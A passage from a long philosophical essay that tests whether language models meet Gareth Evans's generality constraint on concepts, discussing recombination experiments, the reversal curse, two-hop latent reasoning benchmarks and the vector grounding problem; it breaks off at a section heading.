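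Sam, who has a separate state for each sentence, shows how this can happen. A researcher could make a table that labels each state with a name and a predicate, such as "John, bald" or "John, happy". To replace baldness with happiness in Sam's state for "John is bald", she would change the label to "John, happy", look up the state with that label and put Sam into it. Sam would then respond as if he had heard "John is happy". The swap would work every time, although Sam has no state for being happy, because all the recombination would take place in her table.

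One remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as picking out a direction and copying the component along it, and to exclude mappings such as a table with a hundred unrelated entries. But this assumes that models represent features as directions, which Beckmann and Queloz call the linear representation hypothesis. A model that used a more complicated pattern, such as the circle of months, might fail a simple test even though it recombined its representations. If researchers allow more complicated mappings, however, they might credit a network with structure that it lacks. The 2025 paper calls this a dilemma because nobody has a principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be.

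Researchers can reduce the danger by applying the same procedure to a network with random weights. If the mapping scores just as well there, the score is not evidence of what the trained model has learned. They can also report how the success rate changes with more complicated mappings, to show how much the result depends on the mapping's complexity.

Researchers can also hold out some combinations while they construct the mapping. If the researcher had labelled only ninety of Sam's states, she could not tell from her table which of his other states to use for "Harry is happy". With Wanda, she could learn the state for Harry from "Harry is bald" and the state for being happy from "John is happy", and combine them.

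## How much recombination is required, and where models fall short

The swapping experiments gave uneven results even within a single model. Arithmetic on GPT-J's function vectors often worked for capital cities but hardly ever for opposites. Whether such a model meets the generality constraint depends on how strict the constraint is, which Evans left largely open. Philosophers have since defended some readings weak enough for a honeybee to satisfy and others so strict that an adult human might fail them.

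### Three things to specify

Clapp and Duhau treat Evans's statement as a template: a subject who has the ability to entertain one representation must also have the ability to entertain enough of the others that result from swapping its parts. Anyone who uses the constraint has to say what "ability", "entertain" and "enough" mean.

A sleeping woman has the ability to think that the kettle is empty, in the sense that she would think it if she woke up and looked. Fodor and Pylyshyn idealise much further, following Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, which also depends on memory and attention. In the competence sense, an English speaker can understand a sentence a million words long. A stricter reading of "ability" would count only what the speaker can manage in ordinary conditions.

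"Entertain" also has stronger and weaker readings. On the weakest, the thinker need only recognise a sentence as grammatical. Evans required her to know what it would be for the thought to be true, and some philosophers might add that she should be able to check whether it is. Clapp and Duhau adapt an example from John Searle to show how demanding Evans's standard is. Most people know roughly what it would be for Obama to pass the health care bill. "The health care bill passed Obama" is just as grammatical, but without some background story, we have little idea what would make it true, so even competent adults seem to fail Evans's standard if it is taken strictly.

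Clapp and Duhau point out that a strict setting in one place usually requires a lenient one in another. If all three are strict, probably nobody meets the constraint, and if all three are lenient, almost anything does. They think Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition of systematicity becomes trivial when applied to thought, because it covers only rearrangements of the words already in a sentence and requires only that the thinker recognise the results as grammatical. A mind whose sentences were unbroken wholes, like entries in a phrase book, would have nothing to rearrange, so it would pass without recombining anything. The definition also can't distinguish Sam from Wanda, because no rearrangement of "Fa" is a sentence of their language.

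A trained language model would pass on the weakest reading of "entertain", since it reliably favours grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones.

### Caesar and the prime numbers

In a footnote, Evans exempted some grammatical combinations from the generality constraint, with a proviso about the "categorical appropriateness of the predicates to the subjects". He seems to have meant to exclude what Gilbert Ryle called category mistakes, such as "Caesar is prime". On this view, someone who can think that two is prime, and who can think about Caesar, needn't be able to think that Caesar is prime.

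The philosopher Elisabeth Camp argues that the constraint should have no such exceptions. "Caesar is prime" is absurd, but we can still draw conclusions from it, such as that at least one Roman general is a number and that he is divisible only by himself and one. People rely on inferences like these to interpret metaphors, such as Macbeth's remark that life is a walking shadow. Camp sees no good reason to deny that a sentence has truth conditions when we can reason with it like this.

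Her opponents reply that such sentences are nonsense, even if listeners can do something with the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* divides explanations of what is wrong with them into syntactic, semantic and pragmatic ones. If the fault is pragmatic, the sentence has an ordinary meaning and is just odd to say, so Evans had no reason to exclude it. If the fault is semantic, there may be no thought to exclude, which would make the proviso unnecessary. Grzankowski sees no reason, apart from the demands of particular theories, to rule out the thought that Churchill is prime, but sets the dispute aside.

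Camp's version is more demanding but easier to apply to a language model. A researcher can ask the model what would follow if Caesar were prime, and look for internal states that it also uses when it reasons about seven. To apply the version with the proviso, she first needs a list of the excluded combinations. The list can't just be the combinations that the model gets wrong, or no model could ever fail. Clapp and Duhau raise a similar difficulty for Fodor, who would need to define category violations without relying on what people can think. But the failures that researchers have documented in models mostly involve ordinary facts about people, places and dates, which the proviso wouldn't exclude.

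### Some combinations or all of them

Evans's official statement of the constraint covers every property the thinker has a conception of, although he conceded that the constraint may be "an ideal". Clapp and Duhau cite Duhau (2009), *Conceptuality and Generality*, and Carruthers (2009), *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, among others, for the worry that even normal humans may not satisfy so strong a version.

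Carruthers's example is a bee that can represent nectar as 200 metres north of the hive and the brood chamber as above it, but may be unable to represent nectar as 200 metres north of the brood chamber. The bee navigates by the sun outside and relies on gravity and smell in the dark hive, and it may have no way of combining the two kinds of information. If a concept must combine with all the others that a creature could have, the bee has no concepts. Carruthers prefers a weaker version, which requires a concept to combine with only some others, and concludes that invertebrates do have concepts. Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, replied that honeybees don't satisfy the constraint.

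Carruthers's weak version is very easy to meet. An electronic sign outside a car park may be able to display that level one is full, that level two is full and that level one is closed. If we credited the sign with thoughts, it would pass. Evans wanted the constraint to exclude systems like the sound localiser, but the weak version would let in anything slightly more flexible.

Clapp and Duhau question whether the bee fails even the strong version. They suggest that its thoughts inside and outside the hive belong to two systems of representation with separate grammars, and that the mixed thought isn't well formed in either. This may be right about bees, but if we allowed the defence in general, we could redescribe any gap in what a system can combine as a border between two systems, and the strong version would exclude nothing. To use the defence, we need evidence of the border besides the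 gap itself. Carruthers offers some for the bee, which depends on different senses in the two places.

Imogen Dickie objects to two arguments for the strong version and offers a new argument for an intermediate one, on which anyone who can think that a is F must be able to think a reasonable range of related thoughts. "Reasonable" is vague, but it fits ordinary judgements quite well. We would deny that someone had the concept of being empty if she could apply it only to kettles, but not if there were just one odd case where she couldn't apply it.

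### Thoughts that need a particular cue

Camp has also proposed a reading of "ability" on which, as Clapp and Duhau summarise it, a creature able to think a thought must be able to think it independently of any particular stimulus. A mouse that represented the neighbour's cat as dangerous only while it could smell the cat would not count as able to think that thought, whereas a person can think it when the cat is nowhere near.

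Camp's requirement concerns dependence on particular stimuli, so a language model does not fail it merely because it computes nothing until it receives some text. People also need something to set off their thoughts. A more useful way to apply the requirement is to look at how many different starting points lead a model to the same thought.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) report a serious gap of this kind. GPT-4 correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. GPT-4's training data may have contained much more about Tom Cruise than about his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, so they also trained other models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. Those models could then say who Hawthorne was, but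 when given the title and asked for the composer, they were no more likely to produce his name than a random one.

The models could easily make the same inference when the statement was in the prompt. So they could generally reverse such a sentence, but they had no way of getting from the title to this fact. If the generality constraint concerns only which combinations a thinker can entertain, this is hardly a failure. On Camp's reading it is a failure, because the models could retrieve the fact only in response to one sort of cue.

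People have similar gaps. Most can recite the alphabet forwards much more easily than backwards, and many know a PIN only by the way their fingers move. But someone who can say, when asked about Hawthorne, that he composed *Abyssal Melodies* would usually recognise him as the answer when asked who composed it. Developers can reduce the problem in models by stating facts in both directions in the training text, though a model might then learn each fact twice.

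### Approximate numbers

The philosopher Jacob Beck has argued that recombination is limited in some human and animal thinking too. According to his *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought* (2011), some cognitive states fail to recombine and so have nonconceptual content, which means that such content isn't confined to perception. Clarke's *Compositionality and constituent structure in the analogue mind* (2023) explains and then criticises one of Beck's arguments, which concerns the approximate number system. This system lets people and many animals quickly judge roughly how many things are in front of them without counting.

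In an experiment by Xu and Spelke, six-month-old infants looked at displays of eight dots until they lost interest. They then looked longer at sixteen dots, but not at twelve. Infants who had got used to sixteen dots noticed a change to eight or thirty-two, but not to twelve or twenty-four. The infants seemed to need a ratio of one to two to tell the numbers apart. They could therefore represent eight as fewer than sixteen and twelve as fewer than twenty-four, but apparently not twelve as fewer than sixteen. They had representations of twelve and sixteen but, on Beck's view, couldn't combine them.

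Clarke replies that the comparison is hard but not impossible. According to standard theories of perception, accuracy falls smoothly as two quantities get closer, with no point at which it drops to chance. Sanford and Halberda found that adults comparing collections in the ratio 50 to 51 did better than chance over enough trials. A model with no cut-off predicted the responses of 398 of their 410 participants better than a model in which people give up and guess. Clarke concludes that the representations do recombine, but that noise makes some combinations unreliable.

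If guessing would give 50%, someone who is right 51% of the time needs about 10,000 trials for the difference to reach two standard errors, while someone who is right 60% of the time needs about a hundred. So an infant who gets bored after a few displays can't provide much evidence about hard ratios either way.

Another reply to Beck is that animals such as pigeons probably lack concepts of exact numbers but could have vaguer concepts of amounts, which might meet the constraint.

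Clarke's way of separating noise from inability would be useful for language models, but researchers can't apply it directly. Above-chance accuracy on dots is good evidence of a comparison, since experimenters can rule out most other cues, for example by having people compare dots with sounds. But a language model that does better than chance may be using word associations from its training text. Researchers would need to rule these out before treating the model's errors as noise.

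### Parts that a model has but doesn't combine

In *When Can Transformers Compositionally Generalize In-Context?* (2024), Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues studied a transformer that seemed to have all the parts it needed. They built many mathematical tasks by combining a small number of components. For each task, the transformer was given some solved examples and had to solve another case. The researchers trained it on only some of the possible combinations and tested it on the rest.

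The transformer did poorly on the new combinations, although its design was in principle powerful enough to solve them. The researchers could still read from its activations which components a new task contained, but the model did not use this information to carry out the task. Vegner and colleagues allowed for such cases when interpreting failed tests.

The transformer generalised to new combinations only when Kobayashi and colleagues changed its design so that it worked out the task in one stage and carried it out in another. This suggests the original model had tied the two stages together and learned solutions specific to the combinations it had practised. On Evans's account, having the concept of a component includes being able to use it in new thoughts, so a model doesn't have the concept if it represents the component in a form researchers can read but can't use that representation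 in new combinations.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York City. Given a start, a destination and the turns so far, the models almost always produced a legal next turn. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' directions contained streets that don't exist, some of them at impossible angles.

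A driver at a given corner has the same choices whichever route she took there, so a model with one state for the corner would allow the same turns after every route. The researchers found that the models often treated the same place differently after different routes. When the researchers forced about 1% of turns off the model's preferred route, the share of valid journeys fell from nearly all to about two-thirds.

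People's mental maps of cities are often wrong too, but a taxi driver who knows a corner can usually carry on from it after a diversion, because her knowledge of the corner isn't tied to her usual route. The models' knowledge of a corner did depend on the route, as if a speaker understood "John" differently depending on which sentence came before.

### Two facts and one answer

Nikola Tesla died at the age of 86, and the element with atomic number 86 is radon. A model might state both facts correctly and still fail when asked which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. Researchers call this a two-hop question. They call the reasoning latent when the model has to answer without first writing down the intermediate result, 86.

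In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues trained small transformers on invented facts and tested them on two tasks. Composition required answering a two-hop question, and comparison required saying which of two entities had the larger value of some attribute, such as age. For both tasks, they taught the models some facts individually but left those facts out of the training questions that combined facts.

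The models first memorised their training examples. After much longer training they began to answer new questions, a delayed improvement called grokking. On comparison tasks, they could also answer questions about held-out facts. On composition tasks, they could combine facts in new ways if they had already used those facts in other two-hop questions, but failed with facts they had learned only in isolation.

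Wang and colleagues traced the difference to the order in which a transformer computes. Its layers run once per token, from first to last. To answer a two-hop question, the model retrieves the first fact in its early layers and uses the result to look up the second in later layers, so the second fact must be stored there. But if a model has only had to state a fact directly, it can do so from its early layers, and nothing in training encourages it to store a second copy in the later ones. So by the time the model has identified element 86 as the one it needs, it has passed the early layers that hold the answer.

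Comparison doesn't have this problem. The model can retrieve both ages at the same time in the early layers and then compare them, so it needs only one copy of each fact. When Wang and colleagues made different layers share weights, so that both steps could use every stored fact, composition improved on the facts they had set aside.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues (2024) found signs of the same problem in ordinary language models. They copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model another chance to use the intermediate result. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one such copy led to the right answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this as a gap between forming a representation and reasoning with it, since models often retrieve the intermediate result correctly but their higher layers then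 don't use it.

The storage explanation is probably incomplete, however. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports an attempt to force a model to store newly learned facts in the right order across its layers. The model still couldn't combine two of these facts without writing out its reasoning. It could combine them if they had appeared in the same training document or the same prompt, or if it had learned one of them naturally in pretraining. Perhaps a model can access a fact in more ways when it has learned that fact from many different texts instead of a few artificial sentences, much as networks learned to reuse a verb more freely when their training commands were varied.

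Even a model that answers correctly may not meet Evans's requirement that the same ability be at work in each thought. If the model stores the fact about radon in early layers for direct questions and again in later layers for two-hop questions, two separate states produce its statements about radon. They agree only because training happened to put the same information in both. This makes the model more like Sam than Wanda, and editing one copy could leave the other unchanged. The two-step route from Dallas through Texas to Austin that the replacement experiment revealed may depend on such a duplicate.

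### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Models have improved at latent reasoning, but their results vary widely with the subject matter. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025) introduced SOCRATES, a set of questions that require combining two facts. It leaves out questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training text, because a model could answer those by association. The best models combined the two facts 80% of the time when the intermediate item was a country, and 5% when it was a year.

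If a model had one general way of passing the result of one retrieval to the next, we would not expect a difference this large. The model may have learned to use countries as intermediate steps because text often moves from a person or a city to a country and then to its language, currency or capital, but seldom uses a year in this way. The ability would then work for countries, and perhaps for a few other kinds of thing, but not for everything the model has information about.

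A January 2026 post, *Recent LLMs Can Do 2-Hop and 3-Hop Latent No-CoT Reasoning*, tested models on facts they already knew, in questions like the one about Tesla. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the usual name for written reasoning.)

| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 31% | 7% |

A two-hop question requires one transfer from one retrieval to the next, and a three-hop question requires two. If each transfer succeeded independently 60% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro would get 36% of the three-hop questions right, close to its actual score. The same calculation for Opus 4 gives just under 10%, a little above its actual 7%. These results roughly fit a single unreliable operation applied repeatedly, although a mixture of easy and hard questions could produce similar numbers. Google and Anthropic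 have since released stronger models.

Models can also fail when they don't have to remember anything because all the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with prompts that give three people's birth years, say that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and ask when one of the second group was born. The model has to follow one link and read off one year. Transformers with eight billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, got about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three years. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

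The explanation based on where facts are stored can't account for this result, since the model could read the birth years from the prompt. The model could have a different timing problem, identifying the right person too late to look up the year. The models in this experiment were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Clarke's standard is hard to transfer to results like their 50% score, which is well above chance but which a model could reach without following the link, by eliminating one of the three years and guessing between the other two.

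### What the readings imply

Evans wrote about the ability to entertain thoughts, which two-hop recall doesn't exactly test. Someone can entertain the thought that Tesla's age at death was radon's atomic number without knowing whether it is true. Likewise, a model that can't name the element may still represent the question correctly, so a wrong answer doesn't in itself violate the constraint.

The model can go from "86" to radon when the number is in the prompt, but it often can't when it has to produce the number itself by recalling Tesla's age at death. Either the two representations of 86 are different states, or they are the same state in a place where the model can't use it. Either way, a representation that combines with what else the model has learned in one setting fails to do so in another. This falls short of representational recombination, even if the model meets Evans's requirement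 in some other way.

Suppose we were willing to credit a model with thoughts, and that it could compare any two people's ages. Suppose also that it answered 60% of two-hop questions correctly without writing out the steps, and nearly all of them when it could write them out. The model would fare as follows under the different readings of the constraint.

| Reading | Result for this model |
|---|---|
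| some other combinations (Carruthers) | passes easily |
| a reasonable range of combinations (Dickie) | passes for comparisons, and perhaps for countries as an intermediate step; doubtful for years |
| all combinations, given ideal memory and time | may pass, if writing counts as extra memory |
| all combinations, immediately | fails |
| thoughts available without a particular cue (Camp) | fails for facts that it can reach from only one direction |

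The third row depends on whether it's fair to let the model write. When it writes "Tesla died at 86", the number becomes available to the early layers, which hold the fact about radon. Writing supplies no new facts, so it resembles giving a person extra time and paper for long multiplication. A person who needs paper to multiply 47 by 86 still understands multiplication.

A defender of the model can reasonably appeal to the competence reading, which was meant to abstract from limits of this kind. But that appeal supports a claim about the model together with its text. It doesn't show that the activations recombine within a single pass, and many of the swapping experiments concern what happens there.

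### Human lapses

Under the generality constraint, lapses such as those that follow a concussion don't count against a system, but a limit like the sound localiser's does, because it is there even when everything is working properly. By that standard, a model's two-hop failures are not lapses, since nothing has gone wrong when they occur and they result from how the model is built and what it has learned from. But the normal design of human memory also imposes limits that nobody counts against our concepts. A healthy person can't follow a sentence with five clauses nested inside one another, or keep thirty names in mind after hearing them once.

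It may be better to compare how human and model failures are distributed. Limits on human memory mostly depend on how much someone has to hold in mind, and nested sentences are as hard to follow when they are about kings as when they are about cooks. If a model's errors came only from the number of steps, they wouldn't depend on subject matter either. The drop in performance from two-hop to three-hop questions fits that explanation, but the difference between country and year questions doesn't, since both have the same number of steps. The explanation also doesn't account for why Wang and colleagues' models failed on facts that they could state correctly but had never used in a two-hop question.

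Human memory also depends partly on subject matter. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than random arrangements of pieces, and most people would find it easier to get from a city to its country's currency than from a year to that year's World Cup winner. Some of the models' gap between countries and years could therefore come from practice, as it does for us. But a person who knows that Tesla died at 86 and that radon is element 86 can usually connect the two after a moment's thought, without having practised that sort of question. She may do it by saying "86" to herself, which would make her more like the model that writes it down.

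## Whether internal recombination is enough for concepts

Suppose researchers fixed all these failures and built a model whose representations recombined freely. It would use the same state to represent emptiness in kettles, baths and petrol tanks. Swapping that state for another would change the model's answers as the researchers predicted, even for combinations nobody had written about. The model might still not meet Evans's constraint, because the constraint applies to thoughts and the model's states might not be thoughts.

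SHRDLU, a much older program, shows the difficulty. Terry Winograd developed it at MIT in 1968 to follow typed instructions such as "Pick up a big red block" in a simulated world of blocks, cones and balls. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) treats it as a standard example of symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to symbols. SHRDLU could combine its symbol for red with its symbol for any shape, and the symbol for red had the same function each time. Within its tiny world, it recombined representations thoroughly. Yet few people would say that it had thoughts about colours. Anyone who denies that it did should be able to say what it lacked.

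### Knowing what would make a thought true

Perhaps SHRDLU didn't know what it would be for any of its sentences to be true. Peacocke's proof of the generality constraint starts from such knowledge. Someone who can think that John is bald knows what it is for any object to be bald, so if she also has a concept of Harry, she can think that Harry is bald.

The proof also requires the thinker to understand what combining baldness with Harry does. Lievers explains that Peacocke derives this from the claims that having a concept includes being able to make judgements that involve it, and that judgement aims at truth. This step isn't secure, because being able to judge something about Harry doesn't obviously include being able to judge that he is bald, unless the thinker combines concepts in the same way every time. The swapping experiments bear on that condition, since they test whether a model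 puts a new item through the same process as the old one. They provide much less evidence about whether a model knows what it is for an object to be bald.

To know that, a model would need to distinguish what makes a sentence true from what makes people write it. The Great Wall of China isn't visible from the Moon, though people often write that it is. A chatbot that points this out may only be repeating other people's corrections. A coding agent offers better evidence. If it writes that a file is empty, runs a command to check, and corrects itself when the command lists the contents, it has some practical grasp of what would make its sentence true.

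Evans asked for more than Peacocke did, because he thought that having an idea of an object depends on knowing what distinguishes it from every other object. Two identical kettles differ in where they are at a given time, while the number three differs from four in its position in a series. Peacocke thought this requirement relied on a questionable theory of identity. His own version of the constraint leaves it out and applies equally to kettles, numbers and moments in time.

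Lievers objects that Peacocke's version has become too abstract to explain how anyone comes to know what it is for something to be a kettle. He doubts the explanation could start with anything but objects that people can observe. If he is right, a system that learned only from text has a problem that recombination would not solve. If Peacocke's version is enough, we can ask whether the model uses a state as someone with the relevant knowledge would, regardless of how the state arose.

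### Words or things

SHRDLU's symbol for red stood for a colour because Winograd wrote the code that linked it to one. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could mean anything without people to interpret them, which he called the symbol grounding problem. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters that the learner doesn't understand, never to the things they stand for.

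Language models compute with lists of numbers instead of symbols, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these models face the same difficulty as symbolic systems, which they call the vector grounding problem. A model might reuse one state in "John is bald" and "Harry is bald", but that state might stand for baldness or only for the word "bald" and the words that tend to occur near it.

They illustrate the worry with a story by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two people stranded on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. Then it cuts the cable and answers both people itself. A message it sends about coconuts might make perfect sense to them, but the octopus doesn't seem to mean anything by it.

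A common reply is that a word gets its meaning from its role in relation to other words. Someone who accepts that bachelors are unmarried men, and draws the right conclusions from it, has learned much of what "bachelor" means. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this may fully explain the meaning of words like "and", which consists in logical relations. They reject it for most words, because many different networks of relations are equally coherent and something has to explain why one of them fits our world.

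Suppose someone exchanged "left" and "right" throughout a model's training text. The relations between words would form the same pattern, with two labels swapped, but every "left" would now mean right. Experiments show a similar gap between how words are related and what they refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe one in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 small grids of text characters and a few examples of which direction words went with which positions. GPT-3 could then apply related words to new grids, even when the researchers rotated them. It had evidently learned how directions are related, but relations that fit a rotated world as well as an upright one can't by themselves determine which way is north.

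### The causal history of a model's states

Coelho Mollo and Millière's own answer depends on where a model's states came from. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still talk about it because they learned the word from others, whose use of it goes back to people who had dealt with uranium. The people who wrote a model's training text were likewise in contact with the world, so on this view the model belongs to a similar chain of testimony.

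A causal chain isn't enough for representation. Smoke carries information about fire without representing it, because smoke can't be mistaken the way a representation can. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore add a condition about function. The heart has the function of pumping blood because it evolved to do so, and a heart that doesn't pump is defective. A model's state could likewise acquire the function of carrying information about the world if training preserved it for doing that. The final version of the paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives the two conditions as a suitable causal connection to the world and a history of selection for carrying the information.

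They think posttraining can satisfy the second condition. When people rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true, training favours internal states that help the model get facts right. If the model then says the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin, it has failed at something it was supposed to do, and so has misrepresented the world.

The argument's weak point is that people can only reward answers that seem true to them, so training might give a model's states the function of producing whatever raters will accept. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a state needn't be reliable to have a function, since a deer that runs from every rustle still represents predators. This helps if raters make occasional mistakes, but less if they consistently prefer flattering falsehoods. The argument is stronger where training checks answers against something besides opinion, as when a model's code has to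 pass tests.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the question is how representations connect with things in the world, but argues that it remains unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what a model would gain from a solution if the connection weren't evidence that it understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière do limit their claim in this way, writing in a 2026 post about their paper that a system can have states with content without having a mind. Their solution would therefore give a model representations of John and of baldness to recombine, but leave open whether recombining them amounted to thinking.

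### Evidence about what a state stands for

A state for the English word "bald" should respond only to that word. If it also responded to French *chauve* and to descriptions of a man who had lost his hair, it would stand for more than a word. The Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet comes close to this, since it responds to the bridge in several languages and in pictures.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also cite a study of twelve language models trained only on text and fourteen vision models trained only on images. The researchers found simple mappings from the vectors of one group to those of the other, and the match improved as the models got larger. This would be surprising if the language models' vectors reflected only facts about words, since the vision models were trained without any text.

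Training on pictures doesn't settle whether a model's vectors refer to things in the world, however. CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, connects its vectors for words with its vectors for images, but both sets of vectors are inside the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that CLIP's vectors don't refer to the world, because its training never gave it the function of getting facts right.

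Othello-GPT may be the clearest case. It is a transformer that learned only from lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. The lists record where each player put a disc, but not which discs changed colour. Researchers found that the model still keeps track of the position on the board, and that its representation of the position affects the moves it predicts. An internal state that represents a black disc on a certain square can't just stand for an item in the notation, because the notation has no item for it. However, Othello is a very small world, and its rules determine everything that happens there.

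For ordinary language, researchers could use quotation to test whether a model's internal state represents a word or what the word means. "'Bald' has four letters" is about a word, while "John is bald" is about John. If a model used one state in the same way for both sentences, that state would seem to represent the word. A state that was active only when a text concerned a lack of hair, whatever its wording, would be better evidence that the model represents baldness.

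Part of the difficulty is that a model's internal state usually carries information about both the word and the thing. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) chooses between them by asking how the information is used. His map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. It represents only the streets, because he uses it to find his way and does nothing with it that concerns the ink. This test gives no clear answer for a language model. A chatbot only produces words, but this doesn't show that its states represent only words, since someone giving directions over the telephone also only produces words, and she is talking about streets. Yetman doesn't take a position on whether models represent text or the world.

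Even a model whose states stood only for words could meet the generality constraint. A grammarian who thinks that "bald" is an adjective and "John" a noun has thoughts about words, and she can recombine the parts of those thoughts. A model like this would lack a concept of baldness but might have a concept of the word "bald". In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the stranger possibility that a model's states have contents that don't match human concepts at all. Researchers could then show that a state they label "emptiness" recombines and still be wrong about what it represents.

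### Parsing and thinking

Evans's constraint concerns what a subject can think, but the states that researchers swap belong to parts of a model. Human language processing shows why this difference matters. English speakers reading Lewis Carroll's line "the mome raths outgrabe" can tell that "raths" is the grammatical subject and "outgrabe" the verb. Some process in their minds has worked out the structure and could do the same with any other noun and verb, yet the readers may have no idea what a rath is.

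Linguists describe the result of this process as a parse tree, a representation of how a sentence's parts fit together. Yetman counts parse trees as representations even though people are unaware of them. So a component of someone's mind can recombine representations very freely even though the person has no thoughts with the corresponding content and may not have the concepts of a subject and a verb.

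The tagging system that Feng and Steinhardt found might work like a parser. It tracks which country the text pairs with which person, much as a parser tracks which noun goes with which verb. But the model also answered with the country's capital, which the text didn't mention. A parser couldn't work out from a sentence's grammar that the capital of Thailand is Bangkok.

An important difference between parsing and thinking may be how many other abilities can use the result. Someone who realises that the kettle is empty can fill it, warn a friend or wonder who used the last of the water. A transformer's design makes such sharing easy. As Beckmann and Queloz explain, the layers at a given position all read from and add to one running list of numbers, so what one layer writes is available to the layers after it. The sound localiser's representations, by contrast, stay within one calculation.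 But the two-hop questions show that later layers often can't use the information available to them.

It is also unclear which system to assess. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask in their post whether content belongs to the underlying model, to one module, or to a whole arrangement of models and tools. An agent might use one model to plan and another to write code, with the two exchanging notes. A note could combine what the planner represents about the user's aims with what the coder represents about an error, even if neither model had combined them internally. Whether this counts as recombination by the thinker depends on whether the thinker is a model or the whole agent.

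### Concepts in deliberate thinking

In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) identifies concepts at the level of the whole thinker, as the reusable parts of the deliberate thought people engage in when they plan a journey or work through a problem. He asks readers to imagine a skiing crab in a graduation gown. Nobody has seen one, but people can work out what it is doing with its claws and which way it is heading. On Shea's account, each concept gives access to a large store of information, including images, memories and expectations about how things move. Combining concepts in a temporary mental workspace brings this information together, so the thinker can draw new conclusions.

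Shea agrees with Evans that concepts combine freely. Evans made this a condition on having concepts at all, whereas Shea regards it as an empirical fact about the representations that people deliberate with.

Shea also distinguishes general-purpose from special-purpose ways of combining representations. A rat's hippocampus contains place cells, each of which responds to a particular location. When the rat isn't moving around, one cell can activate another, which represents that the two places are near each other. The rat's brain uses chains of these activations to plan routes. The system can relate many pairs of places, but only by nearness, so it can't represent that one place is warmer than another. A sentence can relate the same two places in any way the language has words for.

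By this standard, the tags in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments look fairly general. Tags from tasks about fruit and coloured shapes also worked for people and countries, so they don't seem specific to the relation of living somewhere.

Shea's account also raises the question of whether a state is part of a thought or a complete message. In an experiment by Valerio Mante and colleagues, monkeys looked at moving coloured dots, and a single pattern of activity in the front of the brain carried information about both colour and motion. Shea argues that the pattern carries two separate messages, either of which could be right while the other was wrong. Features in a language model could also be separate messages. One might indicate that the text concerns a kettle and another that it concerns emptiness, but together they wouldn't amount to the thought that the kettle is empty, since the text might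 be about a full kettle in an empty house.

A model that reasons in writing has something comparable to Shea's workspace, because it can set out several considerations and take them all into account in its next step. It is harder to find a counterpart to Shea's thinker, who directs her attention according to her own goals and values.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz set a lower standard for concepts. They say that a model has conceptual understanding when it has a pattern that connects the different ways something can appear, as the Golden Gate Bridge pattern does. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects such patterns into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding when it replaces a collection of memorised facts with a mechanism that explains them all.

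On this scheme, a model could have concepts before it could combine them into thoughts, which Evans would not have accepted. Suppose someone could pick out the Golden Gate Bridge from any photograph or description, but couldn't think that it was long, or red, or closed for repairs. She could recognise the bridge, but she would lack a concept of it in Evans's sense, because having one would enable her to think any of those things.

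Beckmann and Queloz call features "functionally analogous" to human concepts, but they don't claim that models have concepts just like ours. They think a model's understanding differs radically from a person's because models rely on several mechanisms in parallel. They also report doubts about the tool researchers used to find the bridge pattern, because some of the features it finds may be statistical artefacts.

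### Thinking of something

Grzankowski offers a different account of what recombines. To entertain the thought that seven is prime, he argues, a person thinks of seven, thinks of being prime, and takes the second to apply to the first. Thinking of something is a mental state in its own right, since when asked to think of a number, you can bring seven to mind without thinking anything about it. Anyone who can think that seven is prime and that eight is even has all the separate abilities needed to think, mistakenly, that seven is even.

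On this account, even a language of thought wouldn't guarantee generality. Grzankowski imagines a grammar in which "Peter" can come after "loves" but never before it. This grammar would allow "Mary loves Peter" but not "Peter loves Mary", even though the meaning of every sentence would still depend on its parts in a regular way. He also follows the philosopher Richard Heck in doubting that psychological laws could refer to particular sentences in the head, since different people may have different inner languages.

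If Grzankowski is right, a successful swap of activations shows how a model might implement generality, but not that the model is thinking of anything. His theory allows very different physical systems to have these mental states, so it doesn't exclude a neural network. But it describes thinking of John as a familiar kind of mental state, and gives no test for whether a machine is in that state or merely carries information about John.

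### The case for recombination alone

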